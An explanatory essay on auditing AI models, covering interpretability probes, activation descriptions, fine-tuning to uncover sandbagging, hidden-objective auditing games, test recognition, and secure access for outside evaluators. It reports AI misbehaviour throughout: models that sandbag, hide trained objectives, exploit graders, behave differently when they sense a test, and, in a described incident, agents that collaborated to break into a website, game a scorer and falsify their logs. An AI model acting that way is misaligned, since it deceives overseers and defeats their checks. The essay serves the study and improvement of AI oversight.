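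Another difference is whether mistakes can be corrected in time. Officials can audit ballots before they declare a winner, and a casino can often recover from a bad week. When an AI agent deletes a database or publishes stolen information, the record may show exactly what happened, but reviewing it can't undo the harm. A developer can hold some actions until a person or another program approves them, though this makes the agent slower.

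Auditors can check a voting machine's count against paper ballots, but they have no separate record of the answers an honest version of an AI model would have given. This makes it hard to catch a model that behaves well during every check and badly when it predicts that it won't be caught. If the model subtly favours one company's products or introduces small errors into safety research, each answer may look reasonable, and the people reading it may have asked the model because they could not work out the answer themselves.

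## What an auditor can learn from model weights

A model that behaves well only while someone is checking it has the same weights during the check as afterwards. The cause of its later misbehaviour is therefore already in the weights. An auditor who understood them could find that cause before the model misbehaved, but nobody understands weights well enough to do this.

Programmers write source code partly for other programmers. They name things, leave comments and usually put a rule, such as a slot machine's payout for three cherries, in one place. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its output, whether or not anyone can follow the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, says that people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn".

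An auditor has to run a model and experiment on it to learn what its weights do. If a developer put the weights in a read-only viewing room like North Carolina's, the reviewer would see numbers such as 0.0132 and −0.2071. Reading a trillion of them at one per second would take about 32,000 years, and the reviewer still wouldn't know whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The accompanying files would show how many layers the model has and how they connect, which would interest a competitor more than an auditor.

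### Reading internal activity

A language model processes text through a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the activations depend on the text. Someone using a chat window sees only the words the model produces.

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, which averaged (1, 0, 2) when the model answered honestly and (1, 3, 2) when it followed an instruction to lie. Only the second number differs, so a probe could flag any answer where that number exceeded 1.5. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a real probe counts some more than others, but the method is the same. The auditor collects activations from honest and dishonest answers, finds what distinguishes them,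 and looks for that difference in new conversations.

A probe might find something that only tends to accompany lying, such as nervous phrasing. To check, the auditor can change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A pattern associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the pattern represented the state.

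*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns activations into English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accuracy.

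When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet about a carrot, descriptions of its activations suggested that, before starting the second line, it was already planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted the original and the rewrite back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the ending as intended about half the time.

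### Bringing out hidden abilities

A model may be able to do something that it doesn't do when asked. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals an ability during a test. This could happen because someone trained the model to fool evaluators, because an attempt to remove a dangerous ability only suppressed it, or because the model is deliberately avoiding a result that would lead to restrictions on it.

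An auditor can look for hidden abilities by fine-tuning a copy of the model. Suppose a model answers 35 percent of a set of virology questions correctly. The auditor briefly trains the copy on one correct answer, then tests it on the other questions. If it now gets 75 percent right, the original model must already have had most of the knowledge, because a single example couldn't have taught the copy that much. A smaller rise would be harder to interpret, since even a model with no hidden abilities may do better after training on an example of how the examiners want questions answered.

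Some developers let customers fine-tune certain models without giving them the weights, but they usually check the training examples for dangerous material. An auditor investigating a model's biological weapons risks would need the developer to turn those checks off.

### Testing without the filters

When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal may come from a separate filter or from the model's training. The model may also refuse without knowing the answer. The distinction matters because someone may find a way around the filter, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without it.

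When a model fails to answer a question, the cause may be a filter, training to refuse, or a lack of knowledge. To tell these apart, the auditor first asks the question with the filters switched off, then asks a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. If that version also fails, even with expert prompting and some fine-tuning, the model probably lacks the knowledge.

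An auditor can run both tests without the weights, through an ordinary question-and-answer interface provided by the developer. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer had switched off every filter and supplied a helpful-only version as capable as the real model. With the weights, the auditor can run the model without filters and train away its refusals independently.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

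*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an auditing game that is the best-known test of whether deeper access helps. The researchers trained a model to get high scores from the automated graders used in AI training, even by exploiting the graders' supposed flaws. For example, the model had learned that graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to unsuitable dishes. It had also learned not to admit this.

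Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

This result is suggestive, but only four teams took part. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance it would be the team with the least access. The winning teams also had the training data, which may have helped them more than the weights did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the interpretability tools that had worked on this model did so by helping an auditor trace its odd behaviour to the training data.

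Anthropic therefore repeated the game with an automated auditor that had no access to the training data. With other interpretability tools, the auditor found the hidden aim less than 3 percent of the time. Its success rate rose to 12 to 15 percent when it could also read the new tool's English descriptions of the activations, but it still failed in most attempts.

### When black-box tools did better

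A larger comparison gives less support for access to weights. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 56 models, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses at the behaviour.

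With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without using the target model's internals. Another AI model wrote many different openings, and the target model continued them as plain text, without the usual user and assistant turns. This often brought out things the target model had learned not to say as an assistant.

Tools that used model internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat. Some tools produced false leads. One that was meant to push the model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have.

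One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat. A tool that broke activations into recognisable topics raised this to eight, but two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15.

These results don't show that a customer's access is enough. The best black-box tools require control over the raw text the model receives, which many commercial chatbots don't allow. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also a fairly small model that often failed to use good evidence, and a more capable one might get more from the same internal tools. For now, a developer that refuses to share its weights could still make outside audits considerably better by offering a less restricted interface.

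### Hidden ability is easier to remove than to detect

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the question contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify the two sandbaggers.

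After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, the second team was right about only one of the five models. It missed a sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the distracting habits also set them off.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance. The same training also improved some of the honest models, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

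The second result is more useful than the score suggests. A regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release mainly needs to know what the model can do, and may not need to know whether it was hiding anything. If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 35 to 75 percent, the regulator can judge the model by the higher score. This works even if the auditor wrongly suspects half the honest models of hiding something.

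But training on a different task did not bring the hidden ability back. An auditor therefore needs at least one correct example of the dangerous task itself. Producing that example may require an expert, and the example is sensitive. The method also works best for questions with clear answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability hidden behind a password may be easier to bring out than one that a model conceals for its own reasons.

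### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers can score these games because they planted the faults, but planted faults may be unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually plant faults with a small amount of specialised fine-tuning, and that it is unclear whether tools that find these faults would also find ones that arise naturally.

It also helps an auditor to know which behavior to investigate. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method for comparing a model's internals with those of a set of reference models. In one experiment, the researchers gave models hidden aims, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The internal feature for the planted aim ranked first in all six runs. However, the ranking compared text that displayed the aim with ordinary text, so in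 a real audit, the auditor would first have to discover that the model behaved oddly around desserts.

Studying a model's activations has helped trace at least one naturally occurring fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found from descriptions of the activations that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. However, the investigators had the advantages of working for the developer, being able to search the training data and already knowing about the symptom.

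### Readable explanations can be wrong

English descriptions of activations sometimes contain made-up details, but they are easy to trust too much because they can look like transcripts of the model's thoughts. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text about the rabbit, although the phrase wasn't there. An auditor can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't check a description of the model's intent to deceive someone that way. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across several descriptions and tries to confirm them in other ways.

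Šekrst and Geld raise a deeper objection, which is that training rewards a description for containing enough information to rebuild the activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. A description could therefore identify an activation while giving a false account of its role. Changing the description and watching the model's behaviour is a better test, but the result may still have several explanations.

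The descriptions also leave a lot out. Each tool reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. The method also takes a lot of compute. If each description takes 300 tokens, describing every activation in a 10,000-token conversation requires generating three million tokens.

A clean result from an audit of weights is therefore much weaker evidence than a clean source code review. Reviewers of a small slot game can read every line and say that no line checks the date, but an auditor of weights can say only that certain tools found no sign of a problem in the activity they examined.

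### Models that recognise tests

Eddie Tipton's lottery code depended on particular dates. An AI model can respond to much vaguer signs that a situation isn't real, such as an implausibly convenient email or a company with no history. If these signs make it behave better, the test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

Anthropic used its activation descriptions to estimate how often this happens. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, the descriptions suggested 16 percent of the time that Claude recognized it was being tested, though it never said so. The figure was 26 percent for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a common programming test, and less than 1 percent for real conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

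Nobody can check these figures against the truth. The share fell when researchers made the tests more realistic, as you would expect if the tool were detecting suspicion. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal signal for "this prompt looks artificial" would behave the same way, even if the model drew no conclusion about being tested.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect on the result may be small or large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it doesn't recognise the test and never when it does. If it recognises a random 160 of 1,000 runs, the auditor will see about eight failures instead of ten. But the scenarios most likely to elicit misbehaviour are often the least realistic, so the model might recognise exactly the runs in which it would otherwise have failed, and the auditor would see no failures.

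An auditor with access to activations can find the activity associated with recognising tests, suppress it and run the test again. If the model now behaves worse, the original result was probably too optimistic. The change might also have damaged something else, so the auditor should compare its effect with that of a random change of similar size.

### What outside evaluators receive

Few evaluators have been able to do most of this on a frontier model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels. These describe what the developer provides, whereas the AI Assurance Levels grade confidence in an auditor's conclusion.

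At the lowest level of access, evaluators can question the model before release, read its written reasoning, switch off the filters and use a helpful-only version. The middle level, which Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access, adds fine-tuning and the model's probabilities for each possible next token. The highest level adds full access to activations, more flexible fine-tuning and detailed information about the training data.

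Charnock and colleagues consider the middle level "clearly within reach". They think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks. Companies have already given parts of this access to various outsiders. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. The strongest evidence for weight access therefore comes from developers' own staff and from models that anyone can download.

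Evaluators are also often short of time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fine-tuning and internal tools take time to set up, so deeper access would be of little use to an evaluator with only a few days.

Evaluators also have to take some information on trust. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own test results. The statement told METR something, but METR could have learned more from the results themselves.

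### METR's six days at OpenAI

An evaluator may get more access after something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could and couldn't see.

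The investigators spent six days there over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

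The choice of records mattered. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 records from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. METR substantially expanded and revised its report as it got more data. The report would have been much less complete if the visit had ended after the two days originally planned.

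Some of the records were also unreliable because agents had found a way to make their logs show one command while they ran another. METR found examples in about 7 percent of the records, though the cases it saw were small and obvious experiments. Still, a log that the system under investigation can alter is weaker evidence than a bank statement or a paper ballot.

Three people could not read all the material, far too much for a team that size, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The same model had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had.

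METR had much less access to the model itself. Its investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could read what the agents had done, but could not rerun the situation with a detail changed to see whether the agents would do it again.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Answering either question requires experiments or training records, and METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Isolating the model was a sensible precaution, but OpenAI could have let the investigators question it inside a sealed environment.

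OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, notes in a summary that the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR reported that, except as noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also acknowledged that it chose some of its wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

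### The risk of theft

Developers' main objection to sharing weights is that a leak would be far more dangerous than a leak of slot machine code. A thief with enough computers can run stolen weights the same day without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall or update the stolen copy. When slot machine code leaks, the manufacturer can at least fix the flaws it reveals.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) compare the risks of different kinds of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They rate the risk of model theft as high when an evaluator can read a model's internals, and medium when the evaluator can only ask it questions, because someone could still train a copy on the answers. They consider permission to change the weights the most dangerous kind of access overall, since an attacker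 could remove safeguards or insert a back door. The ratings are judgements based largely on workshops, and Google, which would have to grant such access, supported the project.

The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after Meta sent them to approved researchers. The leak is a strong argument against giving auditors a copy of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting them use the weights on the developer's computers.

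A limit on how much data can leave that computer would make theft far harder. If auditors could take out only one gigabyte of results a day, copying a two-terabyte model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Reducing each weight from 16 bits to four would shorten this to 500 days. Most audit results are text and tables, so the limit could be much lower.

The main proposals for secure access differ in whose secrets they protect and how freely the auditor can experiment:

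| Approach | What it protects | What the auditor can do | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the developer's premises | The weights never leave the building | Almost any experiment | It takes travel and staff time, and the developer may see the auditor's test questions |
| Controlled interface | The weights stay on the developer's servers | Request activations, fine-tuning or changes to internal activity from elsewhere | The developer must build it and decides which requests it accepts |
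| Secure hardware | The weights from the auditor, and the questions from the developer | Run programs that both sides have approved | It is awkward to set up, and physical attacks on the chips may defeat it |
| Cryptographic proof | The weights, even if the auditor is dishonest | Confirm the result of a test that both sides fixed in advance | It needs a great deal of extra computation and leaves little room to explore |

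A controlled interface seems the best choice for routine work. Once a developer has built one, many auditors can use it at little extra cost. The detailed probabilities it returns can reveal parts of a model's design, but the developer can watch for suspicious patterns of requests. Auditors would still need to visit the developer to run unusual experiments that the interface doesn't support.

Secure hardware is most attractive when the auditor also has secrets. A government, for example, may not want an AI company to see its questions about nuclear weapons. The UK institute's trial with Anthropic showed the idea works with a tiny model. Charnock and colleagues say such tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale.

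Cryptographic proofs work well for a fixed test that a developer has to repeat after every update. They are much less useful for finding a hidden objective in a model, because the auditor usually chooses each experiment after seeing the result of the last one.

### Five terms for a weights audit

The terms that North Carolina set for reading source code need substantial changes before they can work for weights:

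| Term | For a weights audit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A team that includes specialists in model internals and in the danger under study, after background checks | Few people can both fine-tune a model and judge its advice on viruses |
| Where | On the developer's computers, through a controlled interface or in person | No extra copy of the weights comes into existence |
| Tools | The auditor's own programs, with permission to run, fine-tune and alter the model | Reading the weights reveals almost nothing |
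| Time | At least 20 business days before a major release, with the right to return | Auditors need to follow up unexpected results |
| Speech afterwards | Free publication of conclusions, but not of dangerous methods | The public needs the finding, while an attacker would want the recipe |

The most important change would be to let AI auditors bring their own tools. In North Carolina, the vendor supplies the tools, and reviewers are not allowed to run the software. An AI auditor limited to the developer's tools would tend to find what the developer had already thought to look for. The developer could scan the auditor's programs for malicious code before allowing them in, but should have to explain any refusal in writing.

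The auditor also needs computing power, which a source code reviewer hardly uses. METR used $400,000 in credits for only six days of work. A developer could make legal access useless by offering only one slow machine, so the access terms should state how much computing power the auditor will get and allow requests for more.

A team of three working for 20 business days would have 480 hours, twice as long as the UK team had in its sandbagging game. That team still misjudged three of five models, so 20 days should be a minimum. The auditor should spend the first few days testing the tools on a model with a planted fault. If the tools miss it, finding no fault in the real model is little evidence that it has none.

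An auditor who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals creates a version more dangerous than the product on sale, so the altered copies should never leave the secure environment. The developer should delete them at the end of the audit, unless an investigation still needs them, and record the deletion.

The developer will want to log everything the auditors do, which is a reasonable protection against theft. But the people who read the logs should be separate from those who train the models. Otherwise the training team would have a copy of the auditor's test, and the next model might pass it without being any safer.

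An auditor should be able to publish the finding that a day of fine-tuning gave a model expert-level skill in a dangerous part of biology, without publishing the training examples used. North Carolina's reviewers are not allowed to tell the public about any flaws they find. If the same rule applied to AI audits, the public couldn't tell whether an audit had found nothing or something terrible.
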